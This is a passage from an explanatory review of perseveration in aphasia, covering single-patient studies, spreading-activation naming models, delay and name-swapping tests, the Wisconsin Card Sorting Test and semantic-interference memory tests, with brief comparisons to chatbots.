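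Even a clear exponential fall fits both explanations, since both involve a residue that fades. To show that the residue fades too slowly, researchers would need to know the normal rate, which is hard to measure because healthy people make so few of these errors. They could instead measure priming in the same patient, using a task that the damage has spared. Normal priming on that task would favour the weak-input explanation. Varying the pause between pictures would also help, because a lag counted in trials can't show whether the old word fades with time or is displaced by later responses.

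### Letters that return in spelling

The same ambiguity arises in writing. *Grapheme-to-lexeme feedback in the spelling system* (2007) describes CM, a patient with dysgraphia (impaired spelling). When CM misspelled a word, letters from earlier words often intruded.

Chance matches are a bigger problem with letters than with words. A stray E will often match the previous word by luck because so many English words contain one. The researchers took about 3,000 intruding letters and counted how often each had appeared in the responses just before. They then replaced each earlier response with a control item, picked at random from about twenty, and counted again, repeating this a million times. The real responses contained the intruding letters far more often than the controls did.

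They also tested whether the letters came from the words CM had been trying to spell or from what CM had written. They counted only letters that CM had wrongly put into the earlier response. The effect was somewhat smaller but did not disappear, so CM's own errors were a source of later errors.

Leftover letters could also influence which word CM chose. CM sometimes wrote a real word that resembled the right one, such as "compute" for "carpet". Some of these errors would occur just because a few wrong letters happened to spell a word. But the researchers estimated that a large proportion came from choosing the wrong word, and those errors contained leftover letters too. They therefore argue that activation must flow back from letters to words as well as forward from words to letters.

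The paper describes CM's letters as abnormally persistent, but the researchers acknowledge in a note that weak signals from the word level would have the same effect, because normal leftover activation would then have more influence. Their argument about feedback requires only that the old letters be strong relative to the new input. Several thousand errors from one patient therefore did not settle whether the old letters persisted abnormally or the new input was weak.

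In 2012 Simon Fischer-Baum and Brenda Rapp compared people with dysgraphia and found evidence that weak activation of the new word's letters leads to letter perseverations, and that in some people a failure to suppress the old word's letters also contributes. Both explanations can therefore be right, in different patients or in the same one, so a finding from one patient may not apply to another.

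### Acetylcholine and a drug trial

In a 2002 study of perseveration in aphasia, Gotts, Incisa della Rocchetta and Cipolotti proposed a shortage of acetylcholine as a cause. Acetylcholine is a brain chemical that makes nerve cells more sensitive to new input, and with too little of it, cells may go on processing the old input. This is a form of the weak-input explanation in which the new word's signal may arrive intact but the cells respond to it poorly.

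Evidence from outside aphasia supports the same conclusion. Berthier and colleagues cite experiments in which healthy people produced intrusions and perseverations after taking scopolamine, a drug that blocks acetylcholine. They also cite a study of people who had died with Alzheimer's disease, in which perseveration was associated with low levels of an enzyme that makes acetylcholine.

One test involved IMC, a woman with aphasia. She took donepezil, which slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, at 5 mg a day for four weeks and then 10 mg for twelve. She also had two hours of speech therapy a week. She was last assessed four weeks after both treatments stopped. In the table, a perseveration is a word related in meaning to the right one that she had already said, heard or seen. The other errors were also related in meaning but were new, as when she called a piano an accordion, then a violin,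 a guitar and a saxophone.

| | Before treatment | 5 mg | 10 mg | Four weeks after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures named correctly, of 60 | 33 | 47 | 37 | 40 |
| Perseverations | 11 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Other errors of meaning | 22 | 25 | 25 | 24 |

On the lower dose, perseverations fell from 11 to 3 and the excess at short lags disappeared. On the higher dose, some perseverations returned, but without an excess at the shortest lags. That excess came back after treatment stopped. The other errors of meaning barely changed. Berthier and colleagues suggest that weak activation of the right word caused the perseverations, while poor suppression of competing words caused the other errors.

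The return of the short-lag excess is the most interesting part of this result because improvement with practice would not explain it. But the drug and the therapy stopped together, so either could be responsible. The researchers also picked IMC because she perseverated so often in the first test, and an unusually high score tends to fall on retesting even without treatment.

The picture test may have contributed to the short-lag errors. It shows four drawings on each sheet, so a patient can still see the previous picture while naming the next. IMC once called a mushroom a "carrot" when a carrot was the next drawing on the sheet, and Berthier and colleagues note that this layout sometimes led to perseverations as well. Shuffling can't show whether the layout contributed, because it breaks up the sheets as well as the order of responses. Showing one picture at a time would solve the problem.

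### RS and TK: local and global perseveration

Exponential decay does not easily explain repeats at very long lags. In the invented example above, the excess would fall below one error in 10,000 by lag 12, yet Eaton and colleagues point out that Cohen and Dehaene's data included repeats after eleven intervening trials. Some of these could be coincidences. A related meaning may also revive the old word, as when a picture of a pumpkin brings back a response the patient gave to a carrot. Or the patient may have a small stock of default sounds and use them when they can't retrieve a word.

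Eaton and colleagues tested these ideas in two men with jargon aphasia, RS and TK. RS, who had had a stroke at 60, mixed non-words with intact everyday phrases and kept saying "catapult" and "caterpillar". TK had had three strokes, the worst at 67. When asked about a picture of a man walking a dog, he said "bark", "talk" and "cork" within a few words of one another.

Four times over a year, each man named, read aloud and repeated the same 40 words, in a new random order each time. Eaton and colleagues scored only the first response to each item. They counted a response as a perseveration if it repeated a whole earlier response or enough of its sounds. About three quarters of each man's errors were perseverations by this rule, compared with an average of 36% in ten people with milder, less fluent aphasia. The comparison matters because a rule that accepts partial matches will also count coincidental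 ones.

The two men differed in how far back the repeated material came from. Of RS's 29 repetitions of a whole response, 14 came after at least four intervening items. Only 10 of TK's 58 did, and nine of those were in picture naming.

Meaning did not explain the long lags. Only one of RS's 29 whole-response perseverations and five of TK's 58 were related in meaning to the picture or word in front of him. Eaton and colleagues also checked whether items that had drawn the same response were related to each other. For example, in one session TK gave the non-word "heest" to seven pictures: a butterfly, a church, a nut, a bottle, a snail, a thumb and a leaf. Those seven pictures make 21 pairs. All his naming sessions together produced 66 such pairs, and five were related in meaning. Re-pairing the items at random produced three related pairs, so five is no better than chance.

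The sounds were more revealing. Both men used English consonants in roughly the usual proportions overall, but RS overused "k" and "l", which both occur in "catapult" and "caterpillar". TK overused "h", mostly when naming pictures, the task that produced nearly all his long lags. For RS, the overused sounds were significantly more common in perseverations than in other errors.

TK began many words with "h", and a shared first sound was one of the criteria for a partial perseveration, so the scoring rule would have classed many of those words as perseverations automatically. To avoid this circularity, Eaton and colleagues looked only at naming responses that he had repeated whole. Of these, 31 of 36 contained "h", compared with 2 of 23 errors that were not perseverations. This is a much better test, although a man who draws on a small set of sounds will also repeat whole responses more often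 by chance.

They concluded that there were two mechanisms, both involving a new word that supplies too little activation. Local perseveration occurs soon after the original response, when residual activation from that response overcomes the new word. Global perseveration can occur at any distance from the original response, even on a different day, because the patient fills the gap with default sounds.

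If default sounds cause the long lags, they should be more common in distant repeats than in immediate ones, but this prediction remains untested. In TK's naming, default sounds appeared in 17 of 18 later repeats and 14 of 18 immediate ones, but "h" was so common in his speech that the comparison is weak evidence. Eaton and colleagues also did not compare the lags with shuffled trials, and they acknowledge that some whole-response repeats may have arisen by chance from a limited set of sounds.

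Shuffling would not necessarily detect global perseveration. If "heest" occurs just as often early and late in a session, the shuffled trials will contain as many repeats as the real ones. Berthier and colleagues see this as a strength of the method because it excludes a standing bias towards one word, but Eaton and colleagues regard that bias as one of the two things to explain. A researcher who wants to study both kinds needs to compare the real trials with shuffled trials for local perseveration, and with other sessions or other speakers for global perseveration. A chatbot that mentions goblins in its first reply is closer to the global pattern.

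When RS and TK repeated a whole response, it was usually a real word. RS repeated 25 words and 4 non-words, although his errors overall included more non-words than words. Eaton and colleagues attribute this to feedback, much as the spelling researchers did for CM. If a combination of sounds forms a word, that word becomes active and reinforces the sounds. Eaton and colleagues couldn't tell whether "catapult" became a habit because it contained sounds RS already favoured, or whether saying it so often made him favour those sounds.

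The distinction may matter for treatment. TK's naming improved over time, while RS showed no improvement even before he had further strokes. Eaton and colleagues suggest that global perseveration may be a worse sign for recovery. Pilkington describes a 1996 study of four people with jargon aphasia that is consistent with this. Two became more accurate. The other two kept producing non-words unlike their targets and also perseverated, as if relying on old material because the new word was unavailable.

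Naming practice should help if the problem is local, because it strengthens the right word. It could make a global problem worse, because every failed attempt uses the default sounds again. Eaton and colleagues therefore suggest drawing or gesture for patients with a global problem. The suggestion is reasonable, but they had only two patients, who differed in many other ways.

### Patients who notice the error

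DW's reaction shows that he was trying to say the right word and that "paper" surprised him, which error counts can't show. When he said it while describing a barbershop, he told Buckingham, "I don't know why it comes out." Buckingham asked whether he had something on his mind. DW said no and insisted, "It just comes out."

DW's remarks make it unlikely that he had misunderstood the task or had chosen to say "paper", so the error probably arose somewhere between his intention and his speech. The remarks don't show whether "paper" was too strong or the right word too weak, because either could happen without his knowledge. One remark does hint that the new word was too weak. When Buckingham asked him to repeat words, DW said of the word he had just heard, "It's right there, then gone." Buckingham suspects that DW's attempts to say the word erased his memory of its sound, since he could still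 match it to a picture when he didn't have to speak.

*Perseveration happens!* also describes the aphasia researcher Jacqueline Stark's distinction between monitoring speech before and after saying it. A patient who is asked to name a cigarette and catches the wrong word in advance might say "No, not a cigar" and then give the right answer. DW caught his errors only afterwards, and he seemed less startled when he said a non-word than when he said "paper" or "pepper".

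Patients who notice their errors cannot always stop making them. The Italian aphasia researcher Anna Basso treated a man who knew he was perseverating and tried to stop, but could not. Luria's patient V. Fed. also recognised her error and then repeated it. RS and TK often tried to correct themselves when naming single pictures, though RS's attempts got no closer to the right word. But neither man showed signs of noticing his errors in connected speech.

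Clinicians disagree about how to use awareness in treatment. Helm-Estabrooks and Albert designed a programme that makes patients aware of their perseverations so they can suppress them. They recommend it for people who are alert, understand speech reasonably well and can still name some things. Basso argues that perseveration needs no separate treatment, because it should decline as naming improves. Her view follows from the weak-input explanation. But even if that explanation is right, the programme could still be useful, because a patient who can stop the old word may gain time to find the new one.

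### What one patient can establish

A single patient can disprove a general claim. DW shows that perseveration can occur without poor attention, and TK, who repeated whole non-words fifteen times over the three tasks, shows that the repeated response needn't be a known word. Comparing patients can also show that two kinds of error are separable, as when R.A.V. repeated whole words and D.U.M. repeated single phonemes.

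We can't learn how common a pattern is from patients chosen because they showed it. IMC came from a trial of 26 people with aphasia, and only one other participant produced any perseverations of meaning in the same naming test, with a total of three. Estimating how often weak activation is the cause also requires data from many patients. Martin and Dell (2007), in *Common mechanisms underlying perseverative and nonperseverative sound and word substitutions*, looked for signs of weak activation in the naming errors of 94 people with aphasia.

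## Group studies and computer simulations of naming errors

Martin and Dell used the errors of these 94 people to test whether perseveration needs a different explanation from other naming errors. Suppose one patient calls a cat a "dog" without having said "dog" before, and another does so after naming a dog two pictures earlier. Martin and Dell hypothesized that both patients make the error because "cat" is too weakly activated. On this account, the only difference is that for the second patient, "dog" still has some activation from earlier, which adds to the activation it gets from the picture of the cat.

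If this is right, people who make many non-perseverative word errors should also perseverate on many words, and the two types of error should be similar in kind. We would have no reason to expect either result if perseveration came from a separate fault in suppressing old words.

### The spreading-activation model

The hypothesis comes from a computer model of naming with three layers of units: features of meaning (such as "furry" or "pet"), words and speech sounds. Connections run both ways between neighbouring layers. To name a cat, the program gives a jolt of activation to a cat's features, lets it spread for a fixed number of time steps and selects the most active word. It then gives that word a jolt, lets activation spread again and selects the most active sounds.

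Martin and Dell (2019), in *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*, describe how activation changes at each step. In symbols, the activation of unit j at time t is

A_j(t) = (1 − q) A_j(t−1) + Σ_i w_ij A_i(t−1) + noise

Here q is the decay rate, the share of its activation that a unit loses at each step, and w_ij is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j. The noise has an average of zero. It is larger for more active units, but even an inactive unit has some. Every connection between meanings and words has strength s, and every connection between words and sounds has strength p.

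In a simplified example, a cat has ten features, each with an activation of 10, and a dog shares three of them. If s is 0.04, "cat" receives 10 × 10 × 0.04 = 4 units in one step and "dog" receives 1.2, so "cat" leads by 2.8. If damage cuts s to 0.01, they receive 1 and 0.3, and noise can reverse the lead of 0.7 much more easily. Faster decay also narrows the lead. If both words lose half their original activation, the lead falls from 2.8 to 1.4.

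If "elephant" kept 0.9 units of activation from an earlier picture, it would be unlikely to replace "cat" at a healthy level of 4 units, but it would almost equal "cat" at a weakened level of 1.

The location of the damage affects the kind of error. A low s produces wrong words, usually related ones such as "dog" or "rat". A low p produces wrong sounds, as in "cag", and these sometimes form a real word by chance, such as "mat".

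### Perseverations and other errors in the same people

The results from the 94 people fit the model. Whole-word errors were associated with weak connections between meanings and words, and sound errors with weak connections between words and sounds. Both associations held for perseverations and for new errors. Perseverations and new errors were also distributed similarly across categories.

Some of this agreement comes from the method: researchers estimate s and p from a patient's naming errors, so a low s is bound to go with many wrong words. Martin and Dell's stronger evidence is that people who perseverated on whole words also tended to give no answer to some pictures. That makes sense if new words are hard to reach, but not if old words are so strong that they beat healthy new ones. Still, a correlation across 94 people could easily hide a few whose main problem is suppressing old words.

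Pilkington, Keidel and colleagues (2017), in *Sources of Phoneme Errors in Repetition*, looked for the same association in jargon aphasia, where errors of sound are much more severe. They asked people to repeat 80 words and measured how closely each non-word resembled its target:

overlap = 2 × shared phonemes / (phonemes in target + phonemes in response)

"Cag" for "cat" scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67, because the two share two of their three sounds. A non-word counted as a neologism if it scored 0.5 or less. In 23 of 25 people with jargon aphasia, neologisms still scored above the 0.18 expected by chance, so the target's sounds were evidently activated, but too weakly.

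Only one of the 25 people had a separate cluster of non-words unlike their targets. This is evidence against the idea that people with jargon aphasia fill gaps with default sounds, as Eaton and colleagues proposed for RS and TK. But a person repeating a word has just heard its sounds, unlike someone naming a picture. TK's repeats at long lags came mostly from naming, so word repetition may be the wrong task for finding default sounds.

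People who produced more perseverative non-words also tended to produce more non-words of other kinds (correlation 0.56). Part of this correlation could be coincidence, because Pilkington and colleagues counted a non-word as perseverative if it contained a wrong phoneme that had also occurred in the previous response, and someone who produces many wrong phonemes will have many accidental matches. They therefore also checked whether errors matched the ten previous responses more often than they matched randomly reassigned responses. Of the 25 people with suitable data, 13 perseverated more than chance would predict. But the random lists mixed everyone's responses, so someone who favoured a few sounds could exceed chance without being influenced by recent trials.

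Two people produced very many perseverative non-words and few other non-words, as one would expect if suppression had failed. When Pilkington and colleagues excluded them, the correlation rose to 0.75. But most of the new sounds in these two people's errors didn't come from the target either. An extremely weak target would explain that too, so it isn't clear that failed suppression was their main problem.

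### Anticipations and perseverations

Sentences allow a different comparison, because the speaker is preparing later words while saying earlier ones. Someone who means to say "top of the list" might say "lop of the list", which uses a sound too early, or "top of the tist", which uses one too late. Healthy speakers make more anticipations than perseverations, while perseverations are far more prominent in aphasia. The anticipatory proportion expresses the balance as a number:

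AP = anticipations / (anticipations + perseverations)

Dividing the number of anticipations by the total number of anticipations and perseverations gives a ratio that rises as perseverations decline. Thirty anticipations and ten perseverations, for example, give 0.75. Martin and Dell have used this ratio to measure severity and follow recovery. It is much less useful for finding a cause, because weakening the connections and speeding up decay had similar effects on it in their simulations. It also doesn't suit ordinary picture naming, where there is usually no next word to anticipate.

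### A delay that separates two deficits

Weak connections and fast decay both leave the right word with too little activation. Martin and Dell distinguished the two in their 2019 study by making people wait before answering. Waiting should help people with weak connections, which they call a transmission deficit, because activation arrives slowly but keeps arriving. It should hurt people with fast decay, or a maintenance deficit, because the word fades during the wait.

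To simulate the wait, they reduced the model's normal connection strength from 0.04 to 0.0003 and its decay rate from 0.6 to 0.001. The model then behaved much as before but more slowly, and they could follow it over many steps. Eight steps stood for a one-second wait and 25 for a five-second wait.

When the connections were weakened further, to 0.0001, the model named 47% of pictures correctly after eight steps and 65% after 25. Noise also accumulates during the extra steps, but more slowly than the correct word's lead, because random changes partly cancel out. When decay was increased instead, accuracy fell from 94% with no delay to 44% at step 25.

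A unit that receives no new input keeps (1 − q)ⁿ of its activation after n steps, where q is the decay rate. At the normal rate of 0.001, it has about 98% left after 25 steps. At 0.085, the rate that matched patient DS68, it has 49% left after eight steps and 11% after 25.

The researchers built the slow model to explain results they had already collected. Between 2008 and 2018, they had given a 90-picture naming test to 39 people with aphasia. Each picture stayed on the screen for four seconds, and a beep told the person to answer either one or five seconds after it disappeared. Twelve people named more than 90% correctly at both delays, which left little room for change. Of the other 27, six changed significantly:

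| Patient | Correct after 1 second | Correct after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| KG47 | 84% | 97% |
| CI63 | 57% | 73% |
| KC3 | 67% | 80% |
| SL21 | 90% | 78% |
| DS68 | 77% | 53% |
| UN29 | 10% | 2% |

This is a very good design for a diagnostic test because the two deficits change performance after a delay in opposite directions. If both made people worse, but by different amounts, a severe case of one could look like a mild case of the other. The researchers couldn't reproduce a decline in the slow model by weakening connections alone, so they also allowed the decay rate to vary. Someone trying to explain a chatbot's goblins should look for a similar test, in which one change makes goblins more common if the first suspected cause is responsible and less common if the second is.

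The results from individual patients are less certain than the logic. One or two of 27 people would show a significant change by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Four of the six also completed the two delays in separate sessions, so an unusually good or bad day could have contributed.

The other 21 people remain undiagnosed. Some may have both deficits, whose effects can cancel out in the model, and others may have had changes too small to detect. Martin and Dell expected mixed cases to be common, because damage to connections and damage to decay probably occur independently.

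The model's good fit to nine patients is only modest support for it, because its values were chosen by trial and error to match them. A prediction about DS68 is more convincing. Using the values from DS68's naming, the model predicted that the patient would repeat 94% of words correctly after one second and 65% after five. The actual figures were 87% and 58%, so the predicted and actual falls were both 29 points.

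The study didn't count perseverations, but the model suggests that weak connections are more likely than fast decay to cause them. Faster decay affects every unit, so activation left over from an old word should fade faster too. Weak connections reduce the new word's activation but leave the old word's in place. People who improve with a delay should therefore perseverate more than people who get worse, if their naming is otherwise about equally accurate.

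### What lag can and cannot show

In the delay test, the wait comes after the new picture and gives the new word more time. In *Temporal characteristics of semantic perseverations induced by blocked-cyclic picture naming*, Hsiao, Schwartz and colleagues (2009) put the wait before the new picture to test whether old words fade with time.

In blocked-cyclic naming, a person repeatedly names a small set of pictures. A typical block, such as those in *The Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in the Production and Comprehension*, shows four pictures four times, in a different order each time, for a total of 16 trials. Researchers compare blocks in which all the pictures come from one category, such as clothing, with blocks that mix categories.

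In *Lexical selection in the semantically blocked cyclic naming task*, healthy people named related pictures 22 milliseconds faster than unrelated ones in the first cycle, but 40, 56 and 68 milliseconds slower in the next three. Schnur, Schwartz and colleagues (2006) found in *Semantic interference during blocked-cyclic naming* that people with aphasia make more errors on blocks of related pictures.

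Oppenheim (2011) explains the interference as a side effect of learning. Each time a person names a picture, the connections that led to the word change a little, which makes the same word easier to say next time but related words harder. Saying "shirt" strengthens the connection from the idea of clothing to "shirt". A picture of a coat also activates the idea of clothing, so the person may now say "shirt" instead of "coat". Oppenheim, Dell and Schwartz (2007) built this kind of learning into a model of naming.

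Strategy probably also matters. According to *The Role of Task-Specific Response Strategies in Blocked-Cyclic Naming*, healthy people notice the categories and use them to narrow the possible answers.

Hsiao and colleagues reanalysed the perseverations from Schnur's patients, who had seen the next picture either one or five seconds after each response. If residual activation fades with time, the length of this interval should make a large difference. For example, if a response takes three seconds, trials begin every four seconds with the short interval and every eight with the long one, so an old word should be as weak after one slow trial as after two fast ones.

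They found no reliable difference between the two intervals. Recent words still returned more often than distant ones, although the immediately preceding word wasn't always the most likely to return. They concluded that related trials, not the passage of time, had reduced the old word's influence. On the learning account, correctly naming a coat and a hat strengthens those words relative to "shirt", however long the pauses are. But the study may have missed a real difference between the intervals, and its task repeats related words far more than ordinary naming does.

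This makes lag a weaker diagnostic sign than it seemed from Cohen and Dehaene's decay curve. A steep fall in perseveration as lag increases shows that recent trials matter, but both fading activation and learning can produce it. To tell the two causes apart, an investigator needs to vary the pauses and record whether the old word is related to the new picture.

In *The dual origin of lexical perseverations in aphasia*, Hepner and Nozari (2019) used the relatedness between a repeated word and the new picture to distinguish residual activation from learning. Residual activation should bring back recent words even if they are unrelated to the new picture, while learning should bring back related words even after a long interval. Seven people with aphasia named 444 pictures twice over several sessions. No picture appeared twice in a session, and at least 12 items separated pictures from the same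 category.

Both patterns appeared. Unrelated perseverations had a median lag of 6, and related ones a median lag of 36. People with more severe naming problems had a larger share of short-lag and unrelated perseverations. In a later paper on six people, Hepner and Nozari found clear evidence of each mechanism in different individuals and concluded that either is enough to cause perseveration.

The design partly explains the long lags. If a person correctly says "cat" and then calls the next animal a "cat", at least 12 items must separate the two responses. A person who calls most animals "cat" would also produce related repeats at long lags without having learned anything during the session. The unrelated errors at short lags are harder to explain without residual activation.

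Connectionist models of brain damage also include short-term learning. In a 2004 review, Stephen Gotts and David Plaut discussed an earlier model by Plaut and Tim Shallice of optic aphasia, in which people can't name objects they see but can often show how to use them. The model learns through slow changes to its connections, but each connection also has a short-term part that changes after every response. This slightly biases the network towards patterns it has recently produced. The picture normally overcomes this bias, but after damage it has less influence, and the network may settle into a recent pattern instead.

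Gotts and Plaut thought the model needed more than short-term learning to explain later findings on perseveration. The acetylcholine hypothesis, which Gotts had helped develop, is one possible addition, because a shortage of acetylcholine would make the network depend more on its recent activity, whether that activity persists in the units or has altered the connections.

An earlier response can persist in a person's brain as activity or as a change in connections, and both can happen within one session. An ordinary chatbot can carry an earlier answer forward only through its context.

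### Too little activation or too little inhibition

In *The dual origin of semantic errors in access deficit*, Nozari compared two people with nearly identical results on standard tests. XR, a woman of 56, and QD, a man of 65, had both had strokes. They understood words well and repeated them almost perfectly, and when they misnamed something, they mostly said a related word. But XR answered slowly and usually gave one word, while QD was quicker and often gave several, such as "orange", "peach", "no, apple" for a watermelon.

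Nozari suspected that XR had trouble activating words and QD had trouble inhibiting competitors. She gave them four tasks, along with a group of healthy people:

| Task and measure | XR | QD | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a list of words in mind and judge whether a new word shares a category with any of them (score based on list length) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Press the button matching a square's colour (extra time when the square is on the wrong side) | 67 ms | 171 ms | 72 ms |
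| Name a picture after a misleading first sound, such as "l" for a tiger (times the person gave the misleading word, out of 20) | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Swap the names of two unrelated pictures (extra errors, in percentage points) | 23 | 30 | 3 |
| Swap the names of two related pictures (extra errors, in percentage points) | 6 | 53 | 1 |

XR did badly on the list task, which requires keeping words active but involves little inhibition. QD did badly when he had to hold back a tempting response, even when the response was just a button press.

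The name-swapping task has the same advantage as the delay test. In one version, the person had to say "pig" when shown a car and "car" when shown a pig. In another, the pictures were related, such as a cat and a dog. XR did better with related pictures, while QD did worse. Cats and dogs share features, so seeing one partly activates the other's name. XR needed this extra activation and could hold back the wrong name. QD already had enough activation, and the related name was harder for him to suppress.

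This is strong evidence that the two people had different problems, although their strokes were in opposite hemispheres and Nozari chose them for their similar language profiles. The evidence that QD's problem causes perseveration is weaker. In the long naming test, 42 of XR's 212 wrong words and 59 of QD's 209 repeated something they had said earlier in the session. XR repeated words significantly more often than expected by chance (p = 0.003), but QD's excess was only marginally significant (p = 0.064).

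To calculate chance, Nozari asked how likely it was that an earlier trial would contain the same word if the order were random. Suppose a person gives 123 responses, says "desk" for a table on trial 59 and says "desk" on two other trials. There are 58 trials before this one and 64 after it. The probability that at least one of the other two "desk" responses came earlier is

1 − (64/122 × 63/121) = 0.73

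A repeat under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of perseveration. The method is also seriously limited when every use of a word is an error. If a person says "desk" three times and is wrong each time, two of the errors will follow another "desk" whatever order the trials are in. The count is informative mainly when the person also used the word correctly, because then we can check whether the correct use came before the errors. Because the calculation covers the whole session, a repeat from the previous trial counts the same as one from a hundred trials earlier.

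Both people perseverated most often at a lag of about 21, which was also the average distance between related pictures. This fits Hepner and Nozari's learning account better than an explanation based on a quickly fading residue.

Treatment could also test these explanations. Nozari argues that therapists should find out why someone makes related errors before choosing a therapy, and that people who need better inhibition should practise it in a language task. Her study didn't test a treatment. A trial could give people like XR and QD two kinds of practice at different times, one in reaching the right word and one in holding back competing words. If Nozari is right, XR should benefit more from the first and QD from the second.

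## Rule-switching and word-list tests in patients and in language models

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is well suited to detecting stuck-in-set perseveration because it changes the task itself without warning, whereas picture naming changes only the picture. In other tests, people learn a list of words and then a second, competing list, so words from the first can intrude when they try to recall the second. Researchers have given versions of both kinds of test to language models.

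### How the card test works

The examiner lays out four key cards, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person then takes cards from a pack and matches each to one of the four. The examiner doesn't explain how to match them and only says whether each match is right or wrong.

Suppose the next card shows four green crosses. It matches the green stars by colour, the yellow crosses by shape and the blue circles by number. If the current rule is colour, only the green stars are right. After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. The standard version ends after six such runs or 128 cards.

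The first mistake after a rule change is nearly unavoidable. From it, the person learns that colour no longer works, but not whether shape or number has replaced it. Trying number when the new rule is shape is another mistake, though a sensible one, while going back to colour is a perseverative error. Kopp, Steinke and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts*, define a perseverative error as keeping a rule after being told it is wrong, and a set-loss error as dropping a rule after being told it is right.

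Some cards are harder to score. A single green triangle matches the key card with one red triangle by both shape and number, so if the person puts it there, the examiner can't tell which rule they used. One solution is to use only the 24 cards that match three different key cards, one by color, one by shape and one by number.

### What a learning model adds to the score

A perseverative error shows that someone kept the old rule, but not why. They may have misjudged the feedback, failed to realise that rules can change or attended too narrowly to one feature. To look for the underlying processes, *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel, 2019) fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices of each of 328 patients, all of whom had a single, stable area of brain damage.

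The model gives colour, shape and number an attention weight each, written a. When a card matches three different key cards, the probability of sorting it by colour is

P(colour) = a_colour^d / (a_colour^d + a_shape^d + a_number^d)

Here d is decision consistency, or how closely choices follow the weights. If the examiner says "wrong", each weight changes to

new a = (1 − p) a + p s

The signal s is zero for any feature that matched the chosen key card, and its values for the other features add up to 1. The parameter p is therefore the person's sensitivity to "wrong", and r is their sensitivity to "right". The parameter f controls how far the signal concentrates on the feature with the most weight.

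In an invented example, a patient has been sorting by colour, with weights of 0.90 for colour and 0.05 each for shape and number. The examiner says "wrong". If p is 0.8, the weight on colour falls to 0.18. If p is 0.2, it falls only to 0.72, and it is still 0.46 after the examiner has said "wrong" three times in a row. When d is 1, these weights on colour are also the probabilities that the patient will sort by colour again.

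A patient can make the same error for a different reason. Suppose p is a healthy 0.8 but d is only 0.2, so choices barely follow the weights. This patient has mostly given up on colour but still sorts by it about 30% of the time, because the choices are almost random.

Across the 328 patients, p and d were the parameters most closely related to perseverative errors. Gläscher and colleagues then compared patients with and without damage at each point in the brain, and found that only p was reliably linked to the location of the damage. Patients with low sensitivity to "wrong" tended to have damage in the right prefrontal cortex, mostly in the white matter that connects it to other regions. The result held when they adjusted for the size of the damage and for other test scores, though only at a less strict threshold. It also held in a subset of 239 patients whose damage was spread evenly between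 the left and right prefrontal cortex.

The raw count of perseverative errors pointed to much the same region, so the model added little about where the problem lies. It does suggest a possible reason for the errors, which is that being told "wrong" changes these patients' choices too little. This explanation depends on the model being right, and Gläscher and colleagues compared the model only with simpler versions, which fitted less well. The parameters p and d were also closely correlated, which makes it harder to attribute a particular patient's errors to one of them.

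Even when the estimate of p is correct, a low value can mean either that the patient doesn't take in the word "wrong" or that the patient takes it in but can't act on it. Luria's patient V. Fed., who said "Not that" and then wrote another row of letters, seems to have had the second problem.

### Keeping a rule or repeating a habit

A perseverative error could also be a small habit. *Multi-plasticities*, a chapter on the difference between habits and perseveration, describes a habit as a response tied to a particular cue. The response can return years later when the cue reappears. Perseveration usually lasts for seconds or minutes and always conflicts with the person's current goal. On the card test, someone who has just chosen the green stars might choose them again because the same cue has returned, without following any rule about colour.

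Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023), in *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, tested this idea in three experiments with 40 healthy students each. Suppose a student sorts a green card by colour, presses the button for the green stars and sees the word "switch". Sorting the next card by colour would then be an error, and it would mean pressing the same button if that card is green but a different one if it is blue. Habit should produce more of these errors when the next card is green.

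The students made fewer. The table gives perseverative errors as a percentage of the occasions on which they could have occurred.

| | Same key card and response | Different key card and response |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Experiment 2 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Experiment 3, same hand | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| Experiment 3, other hand | 5.7% | 8.7% |

The difference disappeared when the researchers moved the key cards, so that only the colour or only the position was repeated, and when they changed which button went with which key card. It remained when students responded with the other hand. Kopp and colleagues conclude that students remembered the whole combination of green stars, their position and the word "switch", and that seeing it again reminded them that it had just failed. When the combination was new, they had no such reminder and were more likely to apply the old rule.

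These errors therefore look more like a failure to change rule than a habit. The differences are only two or three percentage points and come from healthy students, but Kopp and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 112 neurology patients in the 2019 study. The pattern may not hold for the most severe cases. Someone who sorts by colour from the first card to the last will make the error every time, whichever key card comes next, and Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that habit may dominate in such a patient.

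### Two lists from the same categories

Card sorting measures whether an old rule persists. The Loewenstein-Acevedo Scales for Semantic Interference and Learning, or LASSI-L, measure whether old words persist when someone tries to learn new ones. The test is built to produce proactive interference:

1. The person learns list A, which has 15 words for fruits, clothes and musical instruments. The examiner names each category as a cue, both when the person learns the words and when they recall them. The person goes through this twice.
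2. The person learns list B, which has 15 new words from the same three categories, and recalls it with the same cues.
3. The examiner presents list B again, and the person recalls it a second time.

If "violin" is on list A and "flute" is on list B, a person who answers "violin" when recalling list B has made a semantic intrusion. About 90% of the intrusions on list B come from list A. The rest are words from the right category that were on neither list.

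Some interference is normal on the first attempt at list B. The second attempt shows whether another chance to learn the words reduces it. If the person still recalls few words from list B, or still gives words from list A, clinicians call this a failure to recover from proactive interference.

This failure may help predict dementia. *Different aspects of failing to recover from proactive semantic interference* (Curiel Cid, Crocco and colleagues, 2024) followed 89 people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, meaning their memory was worse than expected for their age but they could still live independently. Over an average of 26 months, 27 of them developed dementia. At the start, those 27 had averaged 5.3 intrusions on the second attempt at list B, while the others had averaged 2.4. More intrusions predicted faster decline even after the researchers adjusted for general cognitive ability,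 the size of the hippocampus (a region important for memory) and deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease.

In *Semantic intrusion errors differentiate between amnestic MCI*, Curiel Cid, Vaillancourt and colleagues (2025) compared the same errors with results from a blood test for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that rises in Alzheimer's disease. All 108 people had amnestic mild cognitive impairment, and 58 of them had p-tau217 levels high enough to test positive.

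| Average score | Negative blood test (50 people) | Positive blood test (58 people) | Effect size (d) |
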